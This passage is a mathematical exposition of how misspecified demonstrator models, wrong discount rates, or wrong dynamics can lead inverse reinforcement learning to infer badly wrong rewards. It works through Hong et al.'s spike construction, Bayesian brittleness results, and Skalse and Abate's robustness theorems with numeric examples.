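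Halving the width of the interval roughly halves the divergence and barely changes the densities in the table, so the model error can be made arbitrarily small. Any factor above about 2.7 reverses the conclusion. Hong and colleagues use a factor of a billion, for which the interval must be about $7\times10^{-14}$ wide to keep the divergence equally small.

The trick works because maximum likelihood depends only on the density at the recorded actions, while the KL divergence averages over all the actions the demonstrator might take. A spike on a very narrow interval therefore barely changes the divergence.

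### The proof for any dataset

The general proof puts a spike around every recorded action. Write $p(a \mid s;\theta)$ for the density under the assumed model, $M$ for its highest value and $m$ for its lowest. The learner's estimate $\tilde\theta$ is fixed, because the data and the assumed model are fixed. Choose $\theta^*$ as far from $\tilde\theta$ as the parameter range allows. For every other $\theta$, let the demonstrator follow the model exactly. At $\theta^*$ alone, raise the density to $2M$ within $\delta/2$ of each of the $n$ recorded actions, then divide by a number $N$ to bring the total probability back to 1. (Hong and colleagues raise it only to the maximum. The factor of 2 makes up for the division by $N$.)

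For small $\delta$, $N$ is below 2, so the density at each recorded action under $\theta^*$ is above $M$ and higher than under any other $\theta$. A learner with the correct model therefore infers $\theta^*$, and every recorded action is at the top of a spike.

The distance between $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ is at least half the width of the parameter range, since some point must be that far from any estimate. The squared distance is therefore at least a quarter of the squared width, so the theorem's constant should be one quarter instead of one half. For example, if the range runs from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25. In the bandit, the estimate lies at one end of the range, so the error is almost the full width.

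It remains to bound the model error. The spikes have a total width of at most $n\delta$, and $N$ is at least 1, so in every state

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \int_{\text{spikes}} \pi^*(a)\log\frac{2M}{p(a)}\,da \;-\; \log N \;\le\; 2M\,n\delta\,\log\frac{2M}{m} .$$

This is below $\varepsilon$ once $\delta$ is small enough. The required width is of order $\varepsilon/n$, so more data only make the spikes narrower. In the bandit, $M$ is 1.58 and $m$ is 0.58, so with 100 observations and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each spike must be about 0.00002 wide. The bound needs a density that is finite and never zero, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

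### What the demonstrator owes to hindsight

The spikes sit exactly where the data fell, so nobody could describe this demonstrator before seeing the data. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice. They also point out that the recorded actions may be unrepresentative of the demonstrator's usual behaviour. In the bandit, the demonstrator chooses an action inside the spike only about once in 570 times, and otherwise acts as the model predicts for a $\theta$ near 0.

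A demonstrator with $\theta$ near 0 who followed the model perfectly could also happen to choose 0.99, and the learner would again infer a $\theta$ near 1, so the spike does not cause the mistake either. Without the spike, the mistake would count as bad luck with the data. The spike changes that label because it makes this rare action the "most likely" one in terms of density.

New actions from the same demonstrator soon correct the error. The original action favours $\theta$ near 1 over $\theta$ near 0 by 0.98 in log-likelihood. Each new action favours $\theta$ near 0 by 0.16 on average, so about six new actions cancel the first. After 100 new actions, the learner would still prefer $\theta$ near 1 in only about 1 in 300 repetitions. With unlimited data, the spike shifts the inferred $\theta$ by less than 0.001.

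The demonstrator would need a new spike around each new action to keep misleading the learner, which would make it a different demonstrator for each dataset. If the demonstrator stays the same, maximum likelihood eventually finds the parameters whose predicted policy has the lowest weighted divergence from the observed one. The true parameters give a divergence below $\varepsilon$, so the inferred parameters must give one at least as low. A large error can therefore persist only if the model predicts nearly the same behaviour for two very different rewards. This does not happen in the bandit, where a $\theta$ near 1 gives a divergence from this demonstrator of about 0.16, some 200 times the model error.

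The spike also depends on the reward in an odd way. A general fondness for certain actions, such as round numbers on a dial, would raise the likelihood of every $\theta$ by about the same factor and barely change their order. The construction needs a demonstrator who is drawn to 0.99 when $\theta$ is near 0, loses interest as $\theta$ increases, and is drawn to it again as $\theta$ approaches 1. The extra factor could fade gradually, from 3 to 1 as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 0.1. Strong log-concavity, the condition behind Hong and colleagues' positive theorem, rules out this double peak, and they found no comparable jumps in the inferred reward in their experiments.

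### Why the proof needs continuous actions

Suppose the learner records only which tenth of the range each action falls in, and sees one action in the top tenth. The model gives this a probability of 15.1 percent when $\theta$ is near 1 and 6.1 percent when it is near 0. To reverse the conclusion, a demonstrator with $\theta$ near 0 would have to choose the top tenth more than 15.1 percent of the time. That requires a KL divergence of at least 0.051, about 66 times the divergence of the spike. With a thousand divisions instead of ten, the minimum is about 0.0006. When the set of actions is finite, reversing the conclusion therefore requires a minimum model error, which falls as the divisions become finer.

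The same reasoning covers any finite set of actions to which the model always gives some minimum probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$ keeps the probability of each action within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ of the model's prediction. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the log-probability of each action is also within a small amount $\eta$ of the prediction. The true parameters fit the data best under the correct model, and swapping one model for the other changes the average log-likelihood of any parameters by at most $\eta$. So under the assumed model, the true parameters fit at most $2\eta$ worse than the inferred ones. The inferred reward can still be far off, but only if the data hardly distinguish it from the true one. With continuous actions there is no such $\eta$, because a small KL divergence does not limit the density at a single point.

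### The same problem in Bayesian statistics

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameters, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that this too can be extremely sensitive to the model. They measure the difference between two models by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities the models give to the same event. For any positive difference, however small, if the data are precise enough, some model within that difference of the original moves the posterior estimate to the top of the range the prior allowed, and another moves it to the bottom. This holds for any amount of data. They call the effect brittleness, and note that it disappears when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

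In their example, which closely resembles the bandit, a model describes a random number between 0 and 1 whose average is near 0 for low $\theta$ and near 1 for high $\theta$. With a uniform prior and one observation at 0.5, the posterior estimate of the average is 0.5. The altered model divides the density by a billion in a narrow interval around 0.5 for every $\theta$ below 0.999. The observation is now far more likely under the highest values of $\theta$ than under any others, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

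Owhadi and colleagues had to alter the model for nearly every $\theta$, because a Bayesian weights each value by its prior probability. The tripled spike in the bandit would not work on a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Even with the correct model, they would give $\theta$ below 0.001 a posterior probability of only 0.2 percent. Maximum likelihood ignores how small that region is and looks only for the highest point. (With the original factor of a billion, the Bayesian would be almost certain that $\theta$ was below 0.001.)

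Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, replied to an early version of the result. They took four observations, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, from a distribution with $\theta = 0.30$, and obtained a posterior mean of 0.26. Cutting tiny notches in the density at these four points for every $\theta$ below 0.99 raises the posterior mean above 0.99, although at $\theta = 0.99$ the chance that all four values would be 0.40 or less is about $10^{-38}$. They object that nobody would know where to cut the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards. This objection applies equally to Hong and colleagues' spikes.

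Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst case in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) add that rejecting only models that depend "too much" on the data would be circular, because the degree of dependence determines the degree of brittleness.

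They also have an example without extreme notches. The task is to estimate the probability that a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, knowing only that its mean is expected to be 0.375. Before any data, the highest possible estimate is 0.5. Suppose every model under consideration gives each observation a probability within a factor $\gamma$ of some reference value. With very precise data, the highest possible estimate after $n$ observations is

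$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-2n}} .$$

With $\gamma = 1.1$ and 20 observations, this is already 0.98. Errors of 10 percent per observation are far more believable than a notch, and they compound when they all favour the same conclusion. This example is harder to dismiss, although it still allows errors chosen to fit the data after the fact. Owhadi and colleagues accept that such worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness. They suggest one alternative, measuring how far the conclusions differ over data drawn at random, which is closer to what a learner planning to collect data needs to know.

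The statistician Michael Evans raises another objection in a review of a companion paper by Owhadi and Scovel. He argues that all real measurements have finite precision, so continuous distributions are only convenient approximations, and one should check whether a paradox survives when everything is finite. He adds that maximum likelihood also loses its good properties when the models are too general, which he blames on the models. In the bandit, whether the paradox survives depends on the precision. The reversal requires a large error in the model if actions are recorded to the nearest tenth, but a small error is enough if they are recorded to the nearest thousandth.

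### A distance that restores stability

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, shows that inference is stable if one measures the change in the model differently. Let $L(\theta)$ and $\tilde L(\theta)$ be the likelihoods of the observed data under two models, scaled so that neither exceeds 1 and $L$ reaches 1. The total variation distance between the two posteriors is then at most

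$$\frac{1}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{prior}}\big|\log L(\theta)-\log\tilde L(\theta)\big| ,$$

where $Z$, the "evidence", is the average of $L(\theta)$ over the prior. This does not contradict brittleness. Owhadi and colleagues compare the models for each $\theta$ by averaging over all the data that might have occurred, so a narrow notch hardly counts. Sprungk compares them at the data that did occur and averages over $\theta$. There, a billionfold notch changes the log-likelihood by 20.7 for almost every $\theta$, which is a very large change. The bandit's tripled spike changes it by 1.1, but for only a thousandth of the prior, and the bound limits the change in the posterior to about 0.002.

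For reward inference, Sprungk's guarantee therefore requires the model to give roughly the right likelihood to the particular actions in the dataset, for most of the rewards that are plausible under the prior. A model that only predicts behaviour well on average may not meet this condition.

The guarantee weakens as data accumulate, because the evidence $Z$ shrinks. In the bandit, under the assumed model, $Z$ is 0.52 after one observation at 0.99 and would be about 0.014 after twenty such observations. Sprungk's upper bounds show only that sensitivity can grow in this way. Cvetković and Lie (2025) also prove lower bounds and conclude that sensitivity must grow in general, in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*.

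This is consistent with the way fresh data correct the error in the bandit, because the two results measure different things. With enough fresh data, the posteriors under the true and assumed models both become very narrow, around values of $\theta$ less than 0.001 apart. After many millions of observations they would hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them would be close to its maximum of 1, even though the two estimates of $\theta$ would still be almost the same.

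## Why can nearly identical policies come from opposite rewards?

The spikes around recorded actions mislead only a learner with limited data. With unlimited data, a large error can persist only if the assumed model predicts nearly the same behaviour for two very different rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that both noisily rational models make such predictions when STARC measures the difference between rewards. For example, someone who slightly prefers one of two actions behaves almost exactly like someone who slightly prefers the other.

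### Separating models

As before, $f$ is the assumed model and $g$ is the rule the demonstrator really follows. Skalse and Abate call $g$ a $\delta$-perturbation of $f$ if the two rules differ, but never by much:

$$d^{\,\Pi}\big(f(R),\,g(R)\big)\le\delta \quad\text{for every reward } R .$$

Here $d^{\,\Pi}$ is a distance between policies, such as the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities. The model $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to $\delta$-perturbation if it is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with every such $g$ that produces only policies $f$ can also produce. A learner who assumes such a model infers a reward with error at most $\varepsilon$, as long as the demonstrator always stays within $\delta$ of the model.

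Whether a model is robust depends on a property of the model alone. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\varepsilon/\delta$-separating if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart:

$$d^{\,\mathcal R}(R_1,R_2)>\varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; d^{\,\Pi}\big(f(R_1),f(R_2)\big)>\delta .$$

Separation requires similar policies to come from similar rewards, whereas continuity requires similar rewards to lead to similar policies. The learner also infers rewards from policies, so its inference goes in the same direction as separation.

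Their theorem states that a model is $\varepsilon$-robust to $\delta$-perturbation exactly when it is $\varepsilon/\delta$-separating. To see that separation is enough, let $R^*$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the inferred one, so that $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$. The demonstrator stays within $\delta$ of the model, so $f(\hat R)$ is within $\delta$ of $f(R^*)$. If $\hat R$ and $R^*$ were more than $\varepsilon$ apart, separation would put $f(\hat R)$ and $f(R^*)$ more than $\delta$ apart, so the reward error is at most $\varepsilon$. The same argument covers a correct model, for which the two policies are identical.

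For the converse, suppose the model does not separate. Then some rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are more than $\varepsilon$ apart although their policies are within $\delta$ of each other. Let the demonstrator swap these two policies and otherwise follow the model:

$$g(R_1)=f(R_2),\qquad g(R_2)=f(R_1),\qquad g(R)=f(R)\ \text{ for all other } R .$$

This demonstrator never deviates from the model by more than $\delta$. But if their true reward is $R_1$, the learner observes the policy that the model assigns to $R_2$, so $R_2$ fits the observed policy perfectly.

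The proof has a small gap. If $f$ gives $R_1$ and $R_2$ exactly the same policy, the swap changes nothing, so $g$ equals $f$ and does not count as a perturbation. But then the model can't be used to tell two distant rewards apart even when it is correct, so it is not robust to any other demonstrator either. The theorem therefore fails only if the model has no $\delta$-perturbations at all. For example, a model that returns the same policy for every reward counts as robust only because no different rule produces just that policy. The gap doesn't affect the noisily rational models.

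### Small preferences in opposite directions

Under the STARC distance, no continuous model is $\varepsilon/\delta$-separating for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any positive $\delta$. The largest possible STARC distance is 1, so this leaves no useful guarantee. Both noisily rational models are continuous, so the theorem implies that neither is robust to even arbitrarily small perturbations.

If a reward $R$ does not give all policies the same value, then $\eta R$ and $-\eta R$ rank policies in opposite orders for every $\eta > 0$, so their STARC distance is always 1. As $\eta$ shrinks, both rewards approach the zero reward. Because the model is continuous, the policies it assigns to them both approach the policy it assigns to the zero reward, so for small enough $\eta$ they are within $\delta$ of each other.

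In the two-action example with $\alpha=1$, the model demonstrator chooses A 51 percent of the time when the reward is 0.02 for A and −0.02 for B, and 49 percent of the time when those rewards are swapped. The table shows how the policies change as the preference gets smaller.

| Size of the preference | Chance of A if A is better | Chance of A if B is better | Euclidean distance between policies | KL divergence | STARC distance between rewards |
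|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 1.36 | 3.86 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0.28 | 0.079 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0028 | 0.000008 | 1 |

A demonstrator who swaps the two policies in the third row has a model error of 0.0008, about the same as the bandit demonstrator with the tripled spike. But here the wrong inference does not depend on the data, because even a learner who knows the demonstrator's policy exactly will conclude that A is worse when it is better.

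An ordinary habit has the same effect as the more contrived case of swapping the policies of two particular rewards. Suppose the demonstrator has a slight habit of choosing A, which adds 0.04 to the log-odds of A whatever the reward. This never changes the probability of A by more than about one percentage point, but the learner will wrongly infer that any demonstrator who prefers B by less than 0.04 in log-odds prefers A. If the demonstrator would otherwise choose A 49.5 percent of the time, the habit raises this to 50.5 percent and produces the largest possible STARC error.

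The two measures of reward error therefore give opposite results about which demonstrators' rewards are hard to infer. Going from 98.9 to 99.9 percent changes the inferred difference in reward by 2.41 but leaves the STARC distance at zero. Going from 49.5 to 50.5 percent changes the difference by only 0.04 but gives a STARC distance of 1.

Errors in estimating the policy can distort the inferred reward in the same way as errors in the model, and Skalse and Abate intend their definition to cover both. If someone picks A 51 percent of the time, B will be chosen more often than A in about 38 percent of samples of 100 choices, but in only about 2 percent of samples of 10,000. More data remove this error but do not change the effect of the habit.

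### Closeness in the ordinary sense

Skalse and Abate trace the result to a mismatch between two distances. A continuous model assigns similar policies to rewards that are close in Euclidean distance, but some of these rewards are far apart in STARC distance. The result would still hold under any other sound and complete distance, with the threshold of 1 replaced by the smallest distance between any two opposite rewards.

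Measured by ordinary length, the reward error can stay in proportion to the policy error. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the learner subtracts a penalty $\psi(r)$ from its objective:

$$\|\hat r-r^*\|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\mu}\,\|\rho_\pi-\rho_E\|_* .$$

$\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the expert and a candidate policy visit each state-action pair, $\hat r$ is the reward that maximises the objective for that candidate policy, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the penalty. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the penalty at $\hat r$ equals $\rho_E-\rho_\pi$. It also assumes that the final policy matches the expert exactly, which makes the gradient zero at $r^*$.

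Suppose the penalty is $\mu/2$ times the squared length of the reward. Its gradient is zero only at the zero reward, so $r^*=0$ and

$$\hat r=\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{\mu}.$$

The inferred reward vector gets shorter as the policy error shrinks, which the bound requires. But its direction comes entirely from the policy error, and an equal and opposite error would reverse it. Both rewards satisfy the bound, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

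A continuous model cannot avoid the problem by ignoring the size of the reward, that is, by treating $\eta R$ like $R$ even when $\eta$ is tiny. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that such a model must return the same policy for every reward. If $f(\eta R)=f(R)$ for every positive $\eta$, then letting $\eta$ shrink to zero gives $f(R)=f(0)$ for every $R$. Exact optimality ignores size but is not continuous, since the predicted policy jumps from always B to always A as soon as A becomes slightly better.

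### Why fixing the length does not help

Skalse and Abate show that their theorem still holds if the learner considers all rewards of some fixed length and no others, even though this can exclude $\eta R$ and $-\eta R$. It also holds if the learner sets a minimum length, because all rewards of exactly that length are still allowed.

Potential shaping can supply the missing length. Choose $R$ at right angles to every trivial reward (one that values all policies equally). Then add the same shaping term $T$ to both $\eta R$ and $-\eta R$. Because $T$ is trivial, it is at right angles to $R$, and Pythagoras gives both sums the same length:

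$$\|\eta R+T\|_2^2=\eta^2\|R\|_2^2+\|T\|_2^2=\|-\eta R+T\|_2^2 .$$

The length the learner requires determines the length of $T$. Shaping does not change how a reward ranks policies, so the two sums still rank them in opposite orders. As $\eta$ shrinks, both sums approach the same trivial reward, and their policies approach each other as before.

With one state, shaping adds the same number to the rewards of A and B. Adding about 0.707 to each turns (0.02, −0.02) into (0.727, 0.687) and (−0.02, 0.02) into (0.687, 0.727). Both new rewards have length 1, but the rewards of A and B still differ by only 0.04, so the policies are still 51/49 and 49/51. Almost all of the length comes from the added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. To restore a bound, the learner must instead set a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects the ranking, which the STARC calculation isolates as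 $c(R)$.

### Which errors are harmless

For the noisily rational models, Skalse and Abate also describe exactly which demonstrators keep the STARC error within $\varepsilon$. The model $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with a different rule $g$ if and only if $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some function $t$ that replaces each reward with one at most $\varepsilon$ away. The demonstrator must therefore behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. If they do, the learner infers $t(R^*)$, or a reward that ranks policies identically, and the error is at most $\varepsilon$. Conversely, if the model is robust, one can define $t(R)$ as a reward that the learner would infer from $g(R)$. The function $t$ may apply any amount of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. It may also include one step that moves the reward by a Euclidean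 distance of at most

$$\|c(R)\|_2\,\sin(2\arcsin\varepsilon)\;\approx\;2\varepsilon\,\|c(R)\|_2 ,$$

where the formula holds for $\varepsilon<0.5$ and the approximation for small $\varepsilon$.

The original conference paper has $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in this formula, which makes the limit about half as large as it should be. The proof omits the factor of one half in the STARC distance. Because of that factor, a distance of $\varepsilon$ means that the standardised rewards are $2\varepsilon$ apart and form an angle of $2\arcsin\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the original limit is 0.100 times the length of $c(R)$, while the correct one is 0.199 times. Demonstrators within the original limit are still harmless, but the formula wrongly excludes some other harmless ones. Skalse and Abate give the correct version in their longer paper.

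This limit is proportional to the length of $c(R)$, so it is smaller for weaker preferences. Suppose the demonstrator behaves as if their reward were their true reward plus a fixed reward $h$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the resulting error stays within the tolerance whenever $c(R)$ is at least about five times as long as $c(h)$. For weaker preferences, adding $h$ can push the error above the tolerance.

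With two actions and one state, the STARC distance between two rewards can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, a demonstrator is therefore harmless as long as they choose the better action more than half the time and choose evenly when the actions are equally good. If the model predicts that the demonstrator chooses A 75 percent of the time, the true figure could be 60 or 99 percent and the learner would still rank the actions correctly. But if the model predicts 50.5 percent and the true figure is 49.5 percent, the learner ranks them in the wrong order.

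When $\varepsilon=0$, the extra step disappears, and scaling is the only remaining change that affects noisily rational behaviour. So the only harmless error by this standard is a wrong value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$.

### How much is at stake?

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their example involves only rewards close to zero, which demonstrators probably rarely have and learners may rarely infer. They respond with the result about fixed lengths, which shows that the problem can still occur when length is restricted. This does not fully answer the objection, because shaping gives the demonstrator nothing to gain or lose by acting differently. The demonstrator in the fixed-length example is therefore just as close to indifferent as before.

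If the inferred reward has the right scale, choosing the wrong action matters little to the demonstrator. With a preference of 0.04, always choosing the wrong action loses 0.04 in reward per step. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the same demonstrator values a random choice between the two actions at up to $\log 2\approx0.69$ per step, about 17 times as much.

The error can be serious because an optimiser ignores the scale of the reward. A machine that maximises a reward of 0.04 for B chooses B every time, as it would for a reward of 4. If the demonstrator really prefers A, this is the worst possible policy. Copying the demonstrator, who chooses A 49 percent of the time, would have earned 49 percent of the difference between the worst and best policies, whereas optimising the inferred reward earns none of it. Normalising the reward before optimising it does not change this choice,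 but it hides that the evidence was nearly even.

The learner cannot tell from behaviour whether the loss is also large in absolute terms, because the same 51 percent could come from a preference of 0.04 with $\alpha=1$ or 4 with $\alpha=100$. A patient choosing between two medicines with confusing labels may choose almost at random even though the choice matters a great deal. Near-random behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator does not care.

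A preference can also have little effect on choices in the demonstrations but a large effect where the machine later acts. Suppose a driver values each minute saved at 1, with $\alpha=1$. The learner assumes that the reward is some number times the travel time. If two roads differ by 2.4 seconds, the model predicts that the driver will take the faster one 51 percent of the time. A slight habit of taking the slower road could reduce this to 49 percent, and the learner would conclude that the driver values each minute *lost* at 1. In a city where two routes differ by ten minutes, the machine would then choose the slower one, which gives the driver 10 less reward. A few demonstrations in that city would have corrected the mistake, because the driver almost always takes a route that saves ten minutes.

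The learner has some warning, because near-random behaviour is visible in the data. If the demonstrator's probabilities are always within two percentage points of the model's, someone who picks A 60 percent of the time must prefer A. The theorem shows that no guarantee holds for every demonstrator, but a guarantee could still hold for those with clear preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is the only one of their negative results that assumptions about the true reward could rule out. Their results for a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics do not depend on the demonstrator being nearly indifferent.

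## Why can a slight error in the discount rate or the dynamics matter so much?

A demonstrator model contains a discount rate and a transition function, and the learner can get either wrong. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount rate or the transition function, however small, can lead the learner to infer a reward with different optimal policies from the true one. They presumed that if the error was small, the inferred reward would still be similar to the true one. A year later, they proved that even a small error can make the two rewards dissimilar, as measured by a STARC metric.

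The discount theorem involves three rates. The learner assumes $\gamma_1$, the demonstrator plans with $\gamma_2$, and the STARC distance compares rewards at $\gamma_3$. If $\gamma_1 \neq \gamma_2$, the model is not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, whatever $\gamma_3$ is. The theorem for transition functions has the same form, with $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$. A learner that ignored the data and always returned the zero reward would be at a distance of exactly 0.5 from every non-trivial reward, so the theorems rule out any guarantee better than this learner's.

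The discount theorem covers every model in which potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, as long as actions affect the next state in at least one state. The dynamics theorem covers every model in which successor redistribution leaves the policy unchanged. Exact optimality and the two noisily rational models meet both conditions. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, which many behavioural scientists consider a better description of people.

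### A detour through a third state

Skalse and Abate explain the discount theorem with an agent that starts in state $s_0$ and can go to $s_2$ either directly or through $s_1$. Suppose the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ gives a reward of 1 and the other steps give 0. Going through $s_1$ is then better by 1 at any discount rate.

Now add $0.95x$ to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract $x$ from the reward for the second. This is potential shaping at a discount rate of 0.95, with a potential of $x$ at $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere. At that rate the two changes cancel. At a rate of 0.96, they change the value of the detour by

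$$0.95x - 0.96x = -0.01x ,$$

so the direct route becomes better once $x$ exceeds 100. The table shows the case $x = 200$.

| | Reward for $s_0 \to s_1$ | Reward for $s_1 \to s_2$ | Advantage of the detour at 0.95 | Advantage of the detour at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 191 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the demonstrator has the original reward and a discount rate of 0.96, while the learner assumes 0.95. Both rewards in the table fit the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. If the learner picks the shaped reward, it reverses the demonstrator's preference at the demonstrator's discount rate, and the STARC distance from the original reward is 1.

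The large rewards may also be the demonstrator's. Suppose the detour is an investment that costs 191 now and pays 200 one step later. At the demonstrator's discount rate of 0.96, the investment is worth 1, so the demonstrator tends to make it. The learner assumes a rate of 0.95 and infers a reward that makes investing better by 1 at that rate. But at 0.95 the true reward makes investing worse by 1. Such rewards are plausible, because decisions about saving and borrowing often involve large costs and benefits that nearly cancel.

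### Firm and slippery ground

For the dynamics, Skalse and Abate use a square grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. The agent chooses up, down, left or right, and on firm ground it moves one step in that direction. On slippery ground it moves either in the chosen direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, each with probability one third. The reward depends only on the direction the agent actually moves. The values below reproduce the effect they describe.

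| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, choosing right earns an average of $(1+1+1)/3 = 1$ under the first reward and $(-1+2+2)/3 = 1$ under the second. Both rewards also average −1 for choosing left and 0 for up or down, so a demonstrator on slippery ground behaves the same with either. On firm ground, diagonal moves never happen, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1.

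The example still works when the two kinds of ground are much more alike. Suppose the agent slips onto each diagonal only 1 percent of the time. Replacing the 2 in the table with 99 (and the −2 with −99) gives an average of $0.98 \times (-1) + 0.02 \times 99 = 1$ for choosing right, as before, and the two rewards are still opposites on firm ground. An even smaller difference in the dynamics would have the same effect if the rewards for the rare diagonal moves were larger in magnitude.

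A learner who also recorded where the demonstrator landed would notice the slips and could correct the transition function. That does not help if the demonstrator is mistaken about the dynamics, such as a person who plans for slippery ground when the ground is firm.

### What the proofs use

Both proofs use a reward $R^\dagger$ that has no effect on behaviour under one setting but ranks policies under another. In the detour, $R^\dagger$ gives 0.95 for the first step and −1 for the second, so the detour is worth 0 at a discount rate of 0.95 and −0.01 at 0.96.

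Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 how to build such a reward in any environment where actions matter. Some state must then exist that the agent can choose to enter more or less often. Put a potential of $X$ on that state alone, apply the shaping at rate $\gamma_1$, and evaluate policies at rate $\gamma_3$. The value of each policy changes by

$$\Delta J(\pi) = X\,(\gamma_1-\gamma_3)\,n(\pi) - X p ,$$

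where $n(\pi)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy enters the state and $p$ is the probability of starting there. (Their proof has a plus sign before the last term, which makes no difference because that term is the same for all policies.) When the two rates are equal, only that last term remains. Otherwise, policies that enter the state more often gain or lose more than the rest.

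For the dynamics, the proof uses one action whose outcomes have different probabilities under the two transition functions. The reward $R^\dagger$ is zero for everything else, and for this action it averages 0 under one function and 1 under the other. For example, if two outcomes each have a 50% probability under the first function, but 51% and 49% under the second, rewards of 50 and −50 give these averages. Such rewards always exist when the probabilities differ, however small the difference.

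A model that assumes the first setting returns the same policy for $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$, although these rewards rank policies in opposite orders under the second setting. The discount theorem then follows because $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ differ, so $\gamma_3$ must differ from at least one of them.

If $\gamma_3$ differs from the learner's rate $\gamma_1$, the assumed model returns the same policy for two rewards at distance 1. A robust model must nearly identify the reward even when the model is correct, so this one is not robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, whatever the demonstrator's rate.

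If $\gamma_3$ differs from the demonstrator's rate $\gamma_2$, there are two rewards at distance 1 from each other under which the demonstrator behaves identically. Any reward the learner infers from that behaviour is therefore at least 0.5 from one of them. This is true whichever model of the demonstrator the learner uses, even the correct one. The proof for the dynamics has the same structure.

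The argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap between $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. It needs the two rates to differ only so that at least one of them differs from $\gamma_3$. A learner who knew the demonstrator's discount rate exactly would face the same problem if someone later used the inferred reward at a slightly different rate. The theorems are therefore largely about ambiguity, in that rewards that are interchangeable in one setting stop being so in another. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate derive both theorems from this failure to transfer.

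If a machine keeps the learner's wrong discount rate and follows the same demonstrator model in the same environment, it reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly, because the learner chose the reward to fit that policy. The harm appears when someone changes the rate, even to correct it. In the detour example, a machine that plans with the shaped reward and a rate of 0.95 takes the detour, as the demonstrator usually does. If someone corrects the rate to 0.96, the machine switches to the direct route.

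These failures also affect demonstrators with clear preferences. This is because the learner can add any multiple of $R^\dagger$ to a reward that fits without changing the predicted policy, and a large enough multiple outweighs the rest of the reward. For any non-trivial true reward, the squares of its STARC distances to $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$ add up to 1, so at least one of those distances is about 0.71 or more. When $\gamma_3$ differs from $\gamma_1$, the learner can therefore infer a reward about that far from the true one, or further.

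A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would choose the original reward in the detour example and avoid the mistake. But no such preference helps when the demonstrator behaves identically under two opposite rewards, as in the investment example, because the learner must return the same answer for both.

### How limits on reward size contain the damage

The damage in the detour depends on very large rewards. Let $D$ be the advantage of the detour to the demonstrator, and let $\hat r$ be the reward that the learner infers for the second step. The learner chooses its rewards so that the advantage at 0.95 equals $D$. At the true rate of 0.96, the inferred advantage is therefore

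$$D + 0.01\,\hat r .$$

If the learner only allows rewards between −10 and 10, it excludes the shaped reward from the table, which includes −200. The error in value is then at most 0.1, and the learner ranks the routes wrongly only if the demonstrator's preference is weaker than that. If the true rate is 0.951 instead of 0.96, the limit falls to 0.01. This limit is proportional to the error in the discount rate, and similar linear bounds hold more generally for errors in both the discount rate and the dynamics.

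Capping the rewards does not restore a guarantee in STARC distance. In the detour, $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$ contain no reward larger than 1, so the cap excludes neither, and they are still opposites at 0.96. The advantage of the detour differs by only 0.02 between them there, but STARC ignores scale. To be sure of the right ranking, the learner needs both the cap and a demonstrator with a clear enough preference, here more than 0.1. The set of rewards that fit the behaviour changes little when the discount rate changes slightly, even though some rewards in it are very far apart.

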